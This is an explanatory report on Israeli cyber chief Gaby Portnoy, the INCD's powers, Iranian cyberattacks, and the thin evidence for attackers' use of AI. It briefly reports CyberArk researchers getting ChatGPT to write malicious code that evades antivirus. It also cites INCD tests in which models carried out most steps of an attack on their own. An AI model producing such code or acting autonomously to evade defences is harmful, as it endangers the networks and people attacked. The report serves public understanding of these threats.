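# Gaby Portnoy on attackers' use of AI in cyberattacks

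## Who is Gaby Portnoy, and what was his agency defending against?

Gaby Portnoy is a retired Israeli brigadier general who ran the Israel National Cyber Directorate (INCD) from February 2022 to March 2025. The INCD is the government agency that defends Israel's civilian networks and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. During his term, generative AI, which produces text, code, images, audio or video on request, became widespread. His term also included the first 17 months of the war that began with Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. In a 2025 interview shortly after he left, he warned that AI was helping attackers as well as defenders. He was referring to AI-assisted attacks, in which people use AI for one or more steps of a cyberattack, such as writing messages or code.

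According to Cybertech, which organises a security conference in Tel Aviv, Portnoy joined the Special Operations Directorate of the Israeli army's Intelligence Corps in 1988 and served for 31 years. He became the corps's head of operations, ran its planning and budgets department, and commanded Unit 9900, which a U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography describes as the visual intelligence unit. He retired in 2019 and was a senior executive at EnVizion Medical, a technology company, before his appointment to the INCD. Cybertech says his term there ended in February 2025, but the State Comptroller of Israel's *היערכות המדינה לאירועי סייבר ותפקודה במהלך מלחמת חרבות ברזל* (2026), an audit of the state's readiness for cyber incidents before and during the war, gives the date as March. Yossi Karadi succeeded him in May 2025.

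### What the INCD could order, and whom

The INCD belongs to the Prime Minister's Office and answers directly to the prime minister. It runs a national emergency response team, CERT-IL, which helps organisations when an attack threatens serious damage, and it publishes defensive guidance for everyone else. Its power to give orders is much narrower than its mission. The State Comptroller of Israel divided the economy by who directs each organisation's cyber defence:

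| Organisations | Roughly how many | Who directs them | Must they comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure operators | Dozens | The INCD or the Shin Bet, the domestic security service | Yes, under a 1998 law |
| Government ministries and their agencies | Dozens | A government cyber unit that takes professional guidance from the INCD | Yes, by government decision |
| Organisations in supervised sectors | Thousands | Eight cyber units inside ministries | It depends on the sector: some units have full authority, some have none |
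| Essential organisations outside those sectors | Hundreds | Nobody | No, the INCD can only advise |
| All other businesses | Hundreds of thousands | Nobody | No, apart from the wartime exception below |

The 1998 law covers telecommunications and internet providers, transport carriers, utilities and the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2024* (2024), a legal guide. Most private companies fall outside it. They have duties under privacy law if they hold personal data, but the INCD could not make them fix a security weakness, even during a serious attack.

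In March 2023 Portnoy wrote to the intelligence minister that protection across the economy was inadequate, chiefly because organisations had not taken the risk seriously enough, and that Israel needed national legislation. The INCD was asking for powers, so it had a reason to describe the gap as wide. But the State Comptroller also found weaknesses, based on certification scores from the INCD and Shin Bet. In 2023 the scores of some critical infrastructure operators, the best-regulated group, implied a limited ability to cope with attackers.

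During the war in Gaza, on 27 November 2023, the government issued emergency regulations for firms that sell digital services or data storage. Gornitzky's *New Cyber Regulations Relating to the War in Gaza* (2023) summarised them for companies. A single breach at one of these firms can expose many of its customers. The Jerusalem Post reported that the INCD had counted about 40 attempted attacks on such firms since the war began. The legal scholar Shwartz Altshuler later recalled that an attack in November on Signature-IT, a hosting and e-commerce provider, disrupted numerous systems, including a shopping site.

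Under the regulations, the INCD, the Shin Bet and the defence establishment's security chief could order such a firm to identify, block or prevent an attack. An authorised officer first had to find a genuine concern that the attack would do material harm beyond the one provider, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Israeli Emergency Regulations on Severe Data Incidents* (2023). A temporary law replaced the regulations on 6 December 2023, and the Knesset, Israel's parliament, extended it twice, the second time to 17 November 2025. Portnoy played down the law's reach, telling The Jerusalem Post in 2025 that it let the INCD enter a company's network only in a grave situation, which the agency had to prove to the Attorney-General's Office. He thought a permanent law was necessary. The government published a draft in January 2026, but The Jerusalem Post did not expect parliament to finish with it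 before 2027.

### Three tasks that AI could make easier

Much of the discussion of AI-assisted attacks comes down to three jobs that attackers already did without it.

Phishing means sending messages that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain passwords, data or access. The attacker needs a believable sender, some knowledge of the recipient and wording that does not reveal the fraud. A foreign group writing to Israelis needs good Hebrew. Generative AI can produce fluent Hebrew with little effort and adapt one message to hundreds of recipients, which used to take a person hours. The recipient still has to be deceived, and a second login check may block an attacker who has stolen a password.

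An influence operation is a covert campaign to shift what a population believes or feels, often through social media or text messages. It needs content, accounts or phone numbers that look genuine, and an audience. AI mostly helps produce the content, such as posts in many voices, fabricated pictures and imitated speech. It helps much less with finding an audience, and without one the posts have no effect.

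The third job is finding vulnerabilities, flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can exploit. This requires scarce expertise, because somebody has to examine a system, notice a mistake and work out whether it is useful to an attacker. AI can take over part of that examination, which lets weak teams attempt what once required strong ones and helps strong teams work faster. The most valuable vulnerability is a zero-day, which is unknown to the software's maker and has no fix yet. Attackers also get in through known flaws that the owner has not repaired, and AI would mainly help them exploit these flaws before they are repaired.

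AI adds volume and polish to phishing and influence campaigns, which any competent group can already run, but in vulnerability research it could give a group abilities it did not have. That matters a good deal for an adversary like Iran, whose skills Portnoy rated as limited.

### The adversaries he named

Portnoy saw Iran as the main threat from the start. In May 2022, three months into the job, he described a sharp rise in attempts to knock Israeli websites offline and blamed Iranians for many of them, according to Dawn (2022). That June, in a speech quoted by Israel Defense's *Israel is promoting “national Cyber Dome,” says cyber chief*, he called Iran "our dominant rival in cyber", together with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran backs, and Hamas, the Palestinian group that then ruled Gaza. He added that attackers now also included proxies, independent criminal organisations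 and private individuals.

Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, both run cyberattacks. Portnoy told The Jerusalem Post in 2025 that rivalry between them used to weaken Iran's efforts, but that they now worked together seamlessly and Iran had doubled its investment in cyber weapons over 18 months. He said Hezbollah had joined these efforts, helping to choose targets, gather intelligence and share capabilities, and had kept attacking after the ceasefire of November 2024. Hamas, he said, had lost its cyber forces in Gaza, and only weaker attacks by its members and allies abroad remained.

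Portnoy said the Iranians were "not a true cyber power" and that Russia had given them some training but no zero-day weapons. This is the judgement of an official with access to secret intelligence, and the interview offers no evidence that an outsider could check. Attacks rose steeply during the war, but his judgement fits what the INCD and the Shin Bet told the State Comptroller, that no cyber incident had significantly damaged the economy up to June 2025.

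The attackers' aims changed during the fighting. According to the State Comptroller, drawing on the INCD's summary of 2024, they first concentrated on influence and on blocking access to services, then turned to destructive attacks such as wiping data, and in 2024 focused on collecting information about individuals and processes in Israel.

### The attack on Ziv hospital

Portnoy returned most often to the attack on Ziv Medical Center in Safed, in northern Israel. It happened in late November 2023, the date given in the INCD statement that Israel Hayom (2023) quoted at the time. The Jerusalem Post's 2025 interview places the attack in December, perhaps because the INCD did not name the culprits until 18 December. An April 2024 article in The Jerusalem Post says "last month", but that sentence repeats one the paper had published when the INCD named the culprits.

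The INCD, the army and the Shin Bet investigated together. They said Agrius, a hacking group they tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence, carried out the attack with Lebanese Cedar, a Hezbollah cyber unit. Portnoy cited the case in April 2024 as proof of closer cooperation between Iran and Hezbollah. The INCD did not explain how the hackers got in, so the claim about who was responsible rests on the Israeli agencies' word.

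The hackers took patient data and published some of it online. How much they took is less clear, because the large figures come from them. They claimed to have 500 gigabytes, including 100,000 health records of Israeli soldiers, according to FDD's *Iran and Hezbollah Conduct Cyberattack on Israeli Hospital* (2023), and 300,000 patient records, according to CTech's *Iran and Hezbollah were behind cyberattack on Israeli hospital*. State prosecutors worked to have the online channels removed.

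It is fair to say that the hackers succeeded in their theft but failed to disrupt the hospital's care. The hospital went on treating patients, and the hackers never reached its medical equipment. The hospital did disconnect many of its electronic services for a time and keep records by older backup methods. Officials said they had stopped the attackers before they could disrupt care, and Israel National News therefore called the plot a failure, which is a little generous given the theft and the disconnected services.

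None of these accounts mentions AI, so the best-documented attack in Portnoy's public remarks cannot support a claim about the tools he later warned of. It is evidence about Iran and Hezbollah, including their willingness to target a hospital in wartime.

### The Cyber Dome

In June 2022, in his first public speech as director general, Portnoy presented AI as a tool for defence. He announced the Cyber Dome, a national defence project named after Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets. He described it as "a new big-data, AI, overall approach to proactive-defense" that would coordinate the detection, analysis and mitigation of threats across the country in real time. JNS's *Israel National Cyber Directorate announces national ‘cyber-dome’* and Tel Aviv University's *Press Kit* (2022) report who he said the attackers were, but nothing about attackers using AI. The speech came five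 months before the release of ChatGPT, so "AI" probably meant software that picks out unusual patterns in large amounts of data.

The system starts by gathering information from all sources into one large data pool, while scanners search Israeli cyberspace for vulnerabilities, INCD official Aviram Atzaba said in remarks carried by Seed Daily. The input includes alerts from the army, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, as well as technical logs. Portnoy compared viewing the logs to seeing a traffic jam without seeing who sits in each car. The INCD can see that data is moving but does not read it.

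The next step is to filter the mass of incoming intelligence. The Week's *How Israel is planning for hybrid wars of the future* (2023), based on a visit to the cyber complex in Beersheba, reported that the intelligence services used generative AI platforms similar to ChatGPT to pick out important threats. CERT-IL then looks for signs of trouble inside Israel. In its war rooms, staff watch live data on screens while machine-learning software checks the same kind of data for anomalies and raises alerts.

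The last step, response, is the one with the least public detail. The scanning system tells owners about their vulnerabilities and how to reduce the risk. Portnoy told The Jerusalem Post in 2025 that it should also spot a threat inside an organisation's own network and "stop it automatically", with several defensive tools in layers, much as Israel's air defences use different interceptors for different missiles. No source shows how much of that automatic response exists. Dark Reading's *AI-Powered Israeli 'Cyber Dome' Defense Operation Comes to Life* (2023) noted that Israel had released no specifics about the mechanisms, and IDSA's *From Iron Dome to Cyber Dome*, a later overview from an Indian defence institute, had to rely on official statements.

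The comparison with Iron Dome also overstates what the project could do in one respect. Iron Dome can intercept a rocket without permission from the people it protects. The INCD could watch and warn widely, but it depended on owners to act on its warnings, except in critical infrastructure and the firms under the wartime law. The State Comptroller also found that before the war the INCD had never measured the protection of the different sectors consistently, and that by the end of 2024 it still lacked a complete picture.

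By then Portnoy had begun to say that AI was helping attackers as well. In an October 2024 assessment summarised by the State Comptroller, he named the AI revolution as one reason attack groups were improving faster than usual.

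## What did Portnoy say about attackers and AI, and what evidence did he give?

Portnoy said very little in public about attackers' use of AI. Apart from the October 2024 assessment, his only known remarks on it are two sentences in an interview with The Jerusalem Post in spring 2025, after he had left office. He did not name a group, a tool or an incident in either. The evidence he gave over the years concerned the number of attacks and who was behind them.

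| Date | Venue | His words on AI | Attackers he named | Attackers' AI use he named | Evidence he gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Cybertech, Tel Aviv | None reported | Iran | None | Counts of attacks |
| June 2023 | Cyber Week, Tel Aviv University | AI as part of the Cyber Dome | Iran, Hezbollah and the hacking group MuddyWater | None | Past attacks, names of individuals |
| November 2023 | CNN interview | None reported | Iran, Hezbollah and the group Soldiers of Solomon | None | Hacked security cameras |
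| April 2024 | Cybertech | None reported | Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Hezbollah | None | A threefold rise in attacks, names and photographs of six hackers |
| June 2024 | Cyber Week | None reported | Iran and two groups he tied to it | None | A threefold rise in attacks |
| Spring 2025 | The Jerusalem Post interview | AI helps attackers and defenders; social media attacks "using AI" | None in connection with AI | Influence campaigns on social media | None for the remarks on AI |

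Reporters quote only parts of a speech, so Portnoy may have said more than they published. They also make mistakes. After the June 2023 speech, one account tied MuddyWater to the Revolutionary Guard Corps and another to the Ministry of Intelligence. But AI was a popular news topic in these years, so reporters would probably have covered a strong warning about it from Israel's cyber chief.

### Two years of speeches about Iran

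At Cybertech in January 2023, Portnoy said Israel had repelled more than 1,000 attempted attacks in the previous year, which together could have crippled the economy, JNS (2023) reported. He called Iran's campaign "organized, coordinated and aggressive", according to All Israel News' *Israel's National Cyber Directorate stopped more than 1,000 attacks in 2022* (2023). He told Tech Monitor (2023) at the conference that Iranian attacks had risen from 88 to 200 a month, and that the number of groups involved had grown from six to 14. He put this down to Iranian investment.

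In the same interview he said that defence was "not about technology because technology and techniques often change". He emphasised collecting, combining and analysing data instead. He may have said so little about AI partly because he expected techniques to keep changing and so had less reason to single one out.

In his June 2023 Cyber Week speech, Portnoy mentioned AI only as part of the Cyber Dome, according to Kahan in *No paruski*. JNS's *Cyber-security czar* (2023) adds that he discussed the February attack on the Technion, an Israeli university, in which hackers he linked to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence demanded a ransom of 80 bitcoins. Neither account reports that he said the hackers used AI.

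A month into the war, Portnoy told CNN he was "very concerned" that Iran would turn to more serious attacks on infrastructure, but the hacks he described were simpler. He said hackers affiliated with Hezbollah had broken into private security cameras to follow the movements of Israeli soldiers, and that the Revolutionary Guard Corps was behind Soldiers of Solomon, a group that boasted of similar hacks. In *Israel's cyber defense chief tells CNN he's concerned Iran could increase severity*, Lyngaas judged that such hacks had done little to their targets and seemed intended to spread stories of Israeli weakness. AI could have helped spread those stories, but neither Portnoy nor the security analysts Lyngaas interviewed mentioned AI.

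Before 2025, Portnoy came closest to saying that attackers use AI at Cybertech in April 2024. *Israel Cyber Chief on the Cyber Dimension of the Swords of Iron* (Kogosowski, 2024) reports that he listed three worrying developments: more intense attacks, closer cooperation between Iran and its allies, and influence campaigns of growing scope and sophistication. AI can make influence campaigns more sophisticated, but so can stolen personal data and better knowledge of the audience, and Portnoy did not say which he meant. He was more specific elsewhere in the speech, where he showed the names and photographs of six members of Black Shadow, the hackers he blamed for the Ziv hospital attack. He said they worked for the Ministry of Intelligence from a civilian office in Tehran.

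In his last big conference speech, in June 2024, Portnoy appealed to other countries to join Israel against Iran. Israel Defense's *Israel's Cyber Chief* reports that he listed countries Iran had attacked, including some that considered themselves Iran's allies, and named two more groups, Homeland Justice and Imperial Kitten. That account does not mention attackers' use of AI either.

### Who was warning about AI at the conferences

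Other speakers at these events did talk about attackers' use of AI, and their words are easy to mistake for Portnoy's. AI was a leading topic at Cybertech 2023, held two months after the release of ChatGPT. In The Media Line's *Soon AI Will Battle AI in Cyberspace, Israeli Experts Predict* (2023), the most detailed forecast comes from Hudi Zack, who had headed the INCD's technology division but no longer spoke for the INCD. He expected attacks too fast for human defenders to counter, and phishing that used cloned voices and deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or videos of real people. In laboratory work, researchers at CyberArk, an Israeli software company, had already got ChatGPT to write malicious code and found a way to hide it from standard antivirus programs.

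Tel Aviv University reprinted press coverage of Cyber Week that June, including an article that quotes Dadi Gertler, executive director of innovation and technology partnerships at Portnoy's agency, the INCD: "Both attackers and defenders enjoy what AI has to offer." Portnoy said almost the same thing in a 2025 interview, so the idea was current in his agency nearly two years before he voiced it there. Gertler gave no example either.

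David Polton, a vice president at the British cybersecurity company Nominet, was more definite in the same article. He said attackers were using AI to find and exploit new vulnerabilities, which made it harder for defenders to keep up. The article gives no example of this, and Polton's company sells security services. Israel's State Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, warned the conference that terrorists and criminals could use AI to cause tremendous damage, but he did not say this had already happened.

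One of the reprinted articles has a subheading saying that Israel's cyber chief "uses generative AI to thwart threats", but the remarks by Portnoy below it are about Iran, Hezbollah and MuddyWater and don't mention generative AI. The subheading probably refers to a speech by Ronen Bar, then head of the Shin Bet, about his own agency's use of generative AI. Its wording is nearly identical to the headline of a Reuters story about Bar in the same collection, so an editor may have applied it to Portnoy by mistake. Even if the subheading were accurate, it would be about using AI for defence.

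### The two remarks of 2025

The Jerusalem Post asked Portnoy how much worse the threat had become during the war. He said Israel had avoided any attack that stopped the country from functioning, but still had many gaps and had to keep pace in a technological race. As an example of that race, he said "artificial intelligence helps both the attackers and the defenders improve".

Portnoy did not say whether attackers or defenders gained more from AI, which is what a defender most needs to know. Even if both gained equally, Israel might be less safe than before, because an attacker can look for one badly protected organisation among hundreds of thousands, and the INCD could not make most of them improve their security.

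The second remark is more specific but harder to interpret. In a discussion of what a cyber version of 7 October might look like, Portnoy said that the events of that day went far beyond their cyber effects, and added that "there were also social media attacks, and using AI". He most likely meant that Israel's enemies used AI in influence campaigns around the time of the Hamas attack. He used the past tense, so he was claiming that this had happened rather than warning that it could. But he did not say who ran the campaigns, where they appeared, or whether AI wrote the posts, produced the pictures or operated the accounts. Without any of those details, an outsider cannot identify the campaign and check the claim.

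He said much more about dangers that do not depend on AI. His model for mass disruption was the accident of 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide. In Israel it temporarily shut down 14 hospitals and four major banks. The software ran deep inside each computer's operating system and received updates automatically, so a single error reached a huge number of customers almost at once. Portnoy said hackers could use similar methods on purpose. They would have to corrupt a supplier's updates or find another product that many organisations share. AI might help them get in, but the scale of the damage would depend on how many organisations use the product.

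He drew a similar lesson from Israel's sabotage of Hezbollah members' pagers, which led him to think an enemy might try to inflict a wider range of disasters on Israel.

He also said that "not all harmful attacks even need to be very sophisticated", and he dismissed an Iranian hack of a nursery school network that March as an attack on an easy target. In his view, Iran was not a true cyber power and had received no zero-days from Russia. Together, these remarks describe an opponent of moderate ability that does harm with ordinary methods.

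Portnoy did not say whether he expected AI to make such an opponent more skilled or only more active. His only example of attackers using AI involved social media, so the interview only weakly supports any claim that he warned specifically of AI-driven hacking.

### What the INCD published during his term

The Israel National Cyber Directorate (INCD) made one claim that was more specific than anything Portnoy said. In its summary of 2024, *סיכום שנה 2024*, the agency reviewed the year's phishing messages and wrote that their wording often made it hard for users to recognise them as malicious. It added that attackers used generative AI tools in these messages, which they had often tailored more closely to their audience.

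The INCD was in a good position to notice the improvement in phishing messages, since it dealt with 4,491 harmful phishing attacks that year, about 80% more than in 2023, when it began this work. AI is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but the agency did not explain how it knew AI was involved, and its summary contains no examples or test results that would confirm it. A short message in good Hebrew could also be written by a fluent speaker or copied from an original. The summary does not identify the senders either, and many may have been ordinary criminals with no link to Iran.

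In an earlier warning about Iranian phishing, the INCD gave a different explanation. Ynetnews' *Cyber Directorate warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks against Israel* reported that in November 2024 the agency said it had identified at least 15 Iranian campaigns since the start of the war, each with thousands of emails. The senders posed as government agencies, foreign researchers and employers. One fake LinkedIn job offer, supposedly from the Israeli weapons maker Rafael, installed a malicious file when the applicant tried to upload a CV.

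Tom Alexandrowicz, who headed the INCD's technological defence division, said these attacks had become more closely tailored to their victims and were based on "data collection and prior research". He did not mention AI. The two explanations could both be true, because attackers can use research to decide what to write and AI to help write it. But the INCD explained the improvement without AI when it described Iran's phishing in detail.

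AI comes up in a few other places in the 2024 summary. The INCD had added a category called hostile content to its count of reports from the public, covering threatening messages and calls, fake news, psychological warfare and deepfake videos. The Jerusalem Post said this category made up 5% of the reports. The agency did not count deepfakes separately, so their share of that 5% is unknown. It also tested three suppliers' online identity checks against deepfakes.

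The INCD reported that attackers now sometimes needed only hours to exploit a newly published vulnerability. AI could have that effect, but the agency did not name a cause. Its investigators had looked into dozens of incidents, and they found that attackers mainly got in by familiar methods, such as leaked passwords, automated password guessing, classic phishing and old flaws in email servers. These methods fit Portnoy's remark about unsophisticated attacks better than his remark about AI. In his foreword to the summary, he wrote about phishing, false information and the Cyber Dome but did not mention AI.

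The last major document of Portnoy's term was the national cybersecurity strategy for 2025–2028, which the INCD published in February 2025. According to Tel Aviv University's *Israel National Cyber Security Strategy*, it drew on the lessons of the war, including attacks on critical infrastructure and attempts to influence Israeli opinion. Shabtai (2025), who had discussed the strategy with the INCD while it was being prepared, gives the most detailed English account in *Analysis and Recommendations for Israel's New National Cyber Strategy*. He writes that its goals include making the public more aware of foreign influence, building a secure digital identification system and preparing for "digital surprises".

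Shabtai does not discuss attackers' use of AI. He criticises the strategy for leaving out quantum computing, so he was looking for missing technologies. He may have thought the strategy dealt with AI well enough, or he may not have considered it a priority. His silence suggests that AI-assisted attacks were not the strategy's organising idea, but it doesn't establish what the full Hebrew text contains.

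### Can the rise in attacks be evidence about AI?

Portnoy's most repeated figure was that attacks had tripled since 7 October 2023. He never connected it with his remarks on AI, although readers could easily do so.

It is unclear what had tripled. In April 2024, The Times of Israel's *Cyberattacks by Iran, Hezbollah have tripled during the war* (2024) reported that the "intensity" of attacks had tripled, while Kogosowski's report of the same speech said the scope of Iran-linked attacks had. Two months later, JNS's *Israeli cyber chief* referred to the rate of Iranian attacks, and Israel Defense to attacks in general during the war. In 2025 Portnoy spoke of "triple the cyber threats". None of these accounts includes the counts behind the figure.

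The INCD's annual report for 2023 counted 3,380 attacks between 7 October and the end of the year, 2.5 times as many as in the same period of previous years, according to CTech's *Israel confronts sharp rise in cyber attacks from Iran and Hezbollah*. Around 800 of the wartime attacks had significant potential for damage.

Ynetnews' *Israel sees 43% surge in cyberattacks, many from Iran and Hezbollah* instead attributes the 3,380 to all of 2023, but The Times of Israel agrees with CTech. Ynetnews also reports an average of 500 incidents a day since the war began, which would make about 43,000 by the end of December, far more than the same article's 13,040 reports for the full year.

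Portnoy's figure and the INCD's could both be right, since he spoke months later and perhaps only about Iran and its allies. Gil Shwed, chairman of the Israeli security company Check Point, told the April 2024 conference that Iranian and Hezbollah-backed attacks had more than doubled. A twofold to threefold rise is therefore credible, and the 2.5-fold figure is the best documented.

It still cannot show that AI caused the rise, because the war changed too many other things at the same time. Iran and Hezbollah had a new reason to attack, and Portnoy said both had begun to escalate by 8 October. ChatGPT had already been available for more than ten months, and nothing about AI changed that week that could explain such a sudden jump. The INCD observed more hackers working for Iran and Hezbollah as the war went on, and Portnoy said Iran had doubled its spending. The agency described the first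 wartime attacks as "simple and unsophisticated", which is the opposite of what one would expect if a new technology were behind them.

Iranian attacks had also surged before. In January 2023, Portnoy described an increase from 88 to 200 a month over about a year, and ChatGPT was available for only the last two months of that period. More groups and more money were evidently enough to double the number of attacks without much help from generative AI.

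The number of reports that the INCD received from the public and organisations also closely tracked the war. It received 13,040 in 2023, 68% of them after the war began, and 17,078 in 2024. The daily average was about 15 before the war, 103 from 7 October to the end of 2023, and 47 in 2024. These figures are only a rough guide to the number of attacks, because frightened people report more and the INCD added the hostile content category in 2024. Still, if AI had been the main cause, the daily number should have kept climbing as the tools improved and spread, but it fell by more than half.

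## How did others respond, and what did his successor add?

The press focused on what Portnoy's speeches said about Iran and Hezbollah, and on his warnings to hackers that they would face consequences. It showed much less interest in his remarks on AI. His successor, Yossi Karadi, has made AI a central theme since November 2025 and has accused Iran by name of using it.

### What listeners took from Portnoy

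Ynet reported in its headline that Portnoy had vowed vengeance against Iranian hackers in his June 2023 Cyber Week speech, and its article criticised him for leaving out Russia. Kahan pointed out that Russian intelligence services and hacker groups linked to the Kremlin had targeted Israeli networks several times in the previous year. When Ynet asked about the omission, the INCD replied that it was ready to counter all attacks and attackers, but named none. This did not explain the omission, because Portnoy had just named individual Iranian and Hezbollah operatives on stage.

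Kahan attributed the silence to government policy, since Israel wanted to maintain relations with Moscow. If he was right, Portnoy chose his subjects partly for diplomatic reasons and may have taken some threats seriously without mentioning them. But Israel had no obvious diplomatic reason to avoid talking about AI. Portnoy may have had little to report about it, or thought Iran was more urgent.

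Two later Jerusalem Post articles that looked back on his term did not mention his remarks on AI. The first, in March 2026, said he had a reputation for success during a war in which cyber threats had tripled. The second, in June 2026, recalled his call a year earlier for a cyber defence coalition with regional partners. Neither article records a reply from another official or a security expert to his comment that AI helped attackers, and the comment was probably too general to provoke one.

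### The October 2024 report and the State Comptroller's audit

Portnoy's earliest known statement about attackers' use of AI is his reference to the AI revolution in the October 2024 report. The State Comptroller of Israel listed seven points in the June 2026 audit, and the reference came under the one on the growing capabilities of Israel's enemies. Portnoy also reported that there were many more attackers and that protection across the economy was insufficient.

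He mentioned AI only in passing. In the State Comptroller's account, he did not say which groups used it, what they used it for or how much of the improvement it explained. He was also arguing for action. He said cyberattacks cost about 12 billion shekels in an ordinary year and that closing the gaps in protection could cut this by up to half.

Many readers will have missed the reference to AI. The State Comptroller's shorter summary of the audit repeated Portnoy's warning of a dramatic improvement in attackers' pace and capabilities but left out his mention of the AI revolution. The Jerusalem Post also left it out.

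Portnoy had an earlier opportunity to raise the subject with ministers in June 2023, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu convened a special forum on cyber and AI. At the forum's only meeting, Portnoy described how well each sector was protected, and participants heard that attempted attacks had grown 2.5-fold in recent years. The State Comptroller does not report whether anyone there discussed attackers' use of AI.

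Most of the audit's criticisms would apply whether or not attackers used AI. From a decade before the war until June 2025, the security cabinet held one meeting devoted to cyber, in 2018. The government ran no national cyber drill in the six years before the war. It held a tabletop exercise in November 2024 and a broader drill in March 2025, but no minister took part in either. According to The Jerusalem Post, Portnoy rarely met or spoke to Netanyahu, probably because a previous prime minister, Naftali Bennett, had appointed him.

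The INCD shared the blame for ministers' lack of information. Its head chairs the committee that oversees computer systems in critical infrastructure and must report to the government on their protection every six months. The agency sent no such reports between 2020 and June 2025, although it circulated summaries of the committee's meetings to several senior offices. The committee did not meet for the first 14 months of the war, when Portnoy was its chairman.

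The State Comptroller also questioned 21 important organisations about their readiness before the war:

- 18 had gaps in their analysis of threats and risks.
- 20 had at least one gap in their plans for handling an attack.
- Seven scored 60 or less out of 100 for having the necessary staff, committees and response teams.
- Two had no system for monitoring attacks, though they later said they had corrected this.

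The INCD objected that the 21 were not a representative sample and that the auditors had ignored safeguards that might make up for a missing one. The State Comptroller replied that the INCD had left out such safeguards in its own 2023 survey. That fairly answers the second objection, but the first still stands because the auditors said the sample was not statistically representative. The percentages therefore cannot describe the whole economy.

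The State Comptroller found that the INCD's records of hundreds of potentially damaging incidents between October 2023 and April 2024 lacked details the agency needed to investigate and learn from them. The Comptroller did not connect this with AI, but incomplete records would make it hard for the agency to tell how often attackers had used it. That may be one reason Portnoy spoke about AI only in general terms.

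The INCD responded that its work during the war had kept Israel's enemies from achieving anything significant. It also pointed to the new cyber law, which had passed its first parliamentary vote the night before the State Comptroller published the audit. Ynetnews' *Government indifference, exposed databases* described another audit, which examined the government's own readiness to use AI. Of 70 public bodies surveyed, 58% had no dedicated AI budget, and 65% said that information security restrictions were a main barrier. This is a problem for Karadi's approach, because the INCD now advises organisations to use AI to defend themselves against AI.

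### What Karadi has said about attackers' AI

Karadi has spoken about attackers' use of AI far more often than Portnoy did. Some of his claims describe what the INCD says it has seen, and others are scenarios for future wars.

| Date | Occasion | Claim | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AI Week conference | Some attackers improve their malware with AI, which can also scan networks and adapt malware to a target | General trend and a claim about capability |
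| January 2026 | Cybertech | AI agents will drive the first cyberwar | Forecast |
| March 2026 | Newspaper interview | Attackers make fewer language errors and find vulnerabilities faster | General trend |
| Spring 2026 | Letter to chief executives | New models can find vulnerabilities and carry out a chain of attack steps on their own | Claim about capability |
| May 2026 | Interview in Washington | Iran improves its disinformation and recruitment messages with AI | Observed use |
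| September 2026 | INCD briefing | Attackers now work at "machine pace" | General trend, supported by test results |
| October 2026 | Document for world leaders | Defence systems will have to act too fast for a person to approve every step | Forecast and policy proposal |
| November 2026 | Cyber Week | Iran is developing an offensive cyber capability that uses AI | Intelligence claim |

Karadi's most concrete claim is that AI has helped Iran improve its text messages to Israelis. In Nextgov's *Iran's hackers are coordinating more closely, Israel's top cyberdefense official says*, he said that Iran had sent hundreds of thousands of these texts during the war that began in late February 2026. Some told people to stay away from bomb shelters because they were closed, and others tried to recruit informants. For a while the messages were in "very bad Hebrew", which gave them away.

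In this claim, Karadi named an attacker, a technique and a change that Israelis could see on their own phones. But he did not explain how the agency knew that AI was responsible, which was also the weakness of the INCD's 2024 claim about phishing. In the same interview he said that Iranian hacking tended to fall when bombing intensified, because operatives could not reach their computers. Iran evidently still needed people and equipment, even with AI.

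Two months earlier, The Jerusalem Post had published an interview with Karadi, conducted before the war with Iran. The newspaper reported that mistakes in Hebrew used to expose even top Russian hackers, and Karadi said AI had removed many of these errors. Attackers could also find vulnerabilities faster, leaving defenders less time to fix them, and could clone a voice to trick people into giving them access to a system. The article gives no example of an attack in which this happened.

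Karadi made similar remarks in November 2025, saying in CTech's *We are moments before the first real cyberwar* that some attackers already used AI to make their malware "smarter and more efficient". He added that AI could scan networks, find weak points and adapt malware to them better than a human, but this was a claim about the technology's capabilities rather than how attackers were using it. He thought AI made every kind of attacker more capable, from a lone teenager to a state, though large differences between them remained.

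Karadi's warnings about AI's capabilities grew stronger after April 2026, when the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at finding vulnerabilities that the company withheld it from the public. According to CTech's *Israel warns CEOs*, he wrote to company leaders that the new models had "broken the complexity barrier" and that organisations of any size were now potential targets. He cited no attack that had used such a model. In May he called these models the "main threat" in cybersecurity. He was also asking AI companies for access to them so that he could scan government systems for vulnerabilities, but had not yet obtained it.

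In September, Avraham Zarok, head of the INCD's technology division, presented figures on these attacks (Kahan, 2026, *27 שניות לפריצה מלאה*). In tests, about 27 seconds passed between the first break-in and full spread through an organisation's network. Advanced models could carry out 28 of the 32 steps of a complex attack on their own, including scanning for vulnerabilities and getting past login checks. AI tools could build a personalised phishing page in about 30 seconds.

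These are the most specific figures the INCD has given for AI-assisted attacks, and they support Karadi's argument that people may react too slowly. But they come from tests rather than attacks on Israel. Kahan does not say which models the testers used or how well they had defended the network, and a result from a weakly protected network would be little evidence of how a well-protected one would fare.

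Karadi made his most serious accusation at Cyber Week on 10 November 2026. Israel National News quoted him as saying "we know" that Iran was working to develop an offensive cyber capability that used AI and could harm the world. His wording implies secret intelligence, but he published none of it. The Yeshiva World's *CYBER WARNING* reported that Iran was trying to acquire AI tools, which would be a lesser claim because anyone can acquire a commercial model. The Hebrew quotation refers to developing a capability and is the better guide to what he meant, but it doesn't specify whether Iran was building its own model or adapting someone else's.

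At Cybertech in January, Karadi also predicted a war between digital systems that could defeat a country without a shot (Wrobel, 2026, *Fought without a single bullet*). In October he sent world leaders a document proposing limits on how much AI defence systems may do alone, according to Israel National News. His example was a system with seconds to decide whether to isolate infrastructure from a suspected zero-day attack. A correct decision might stop the attack, but a mistake could shut down a hospital or the power supply. He wanted humans to keep control of any decision with irreversible national consequences.

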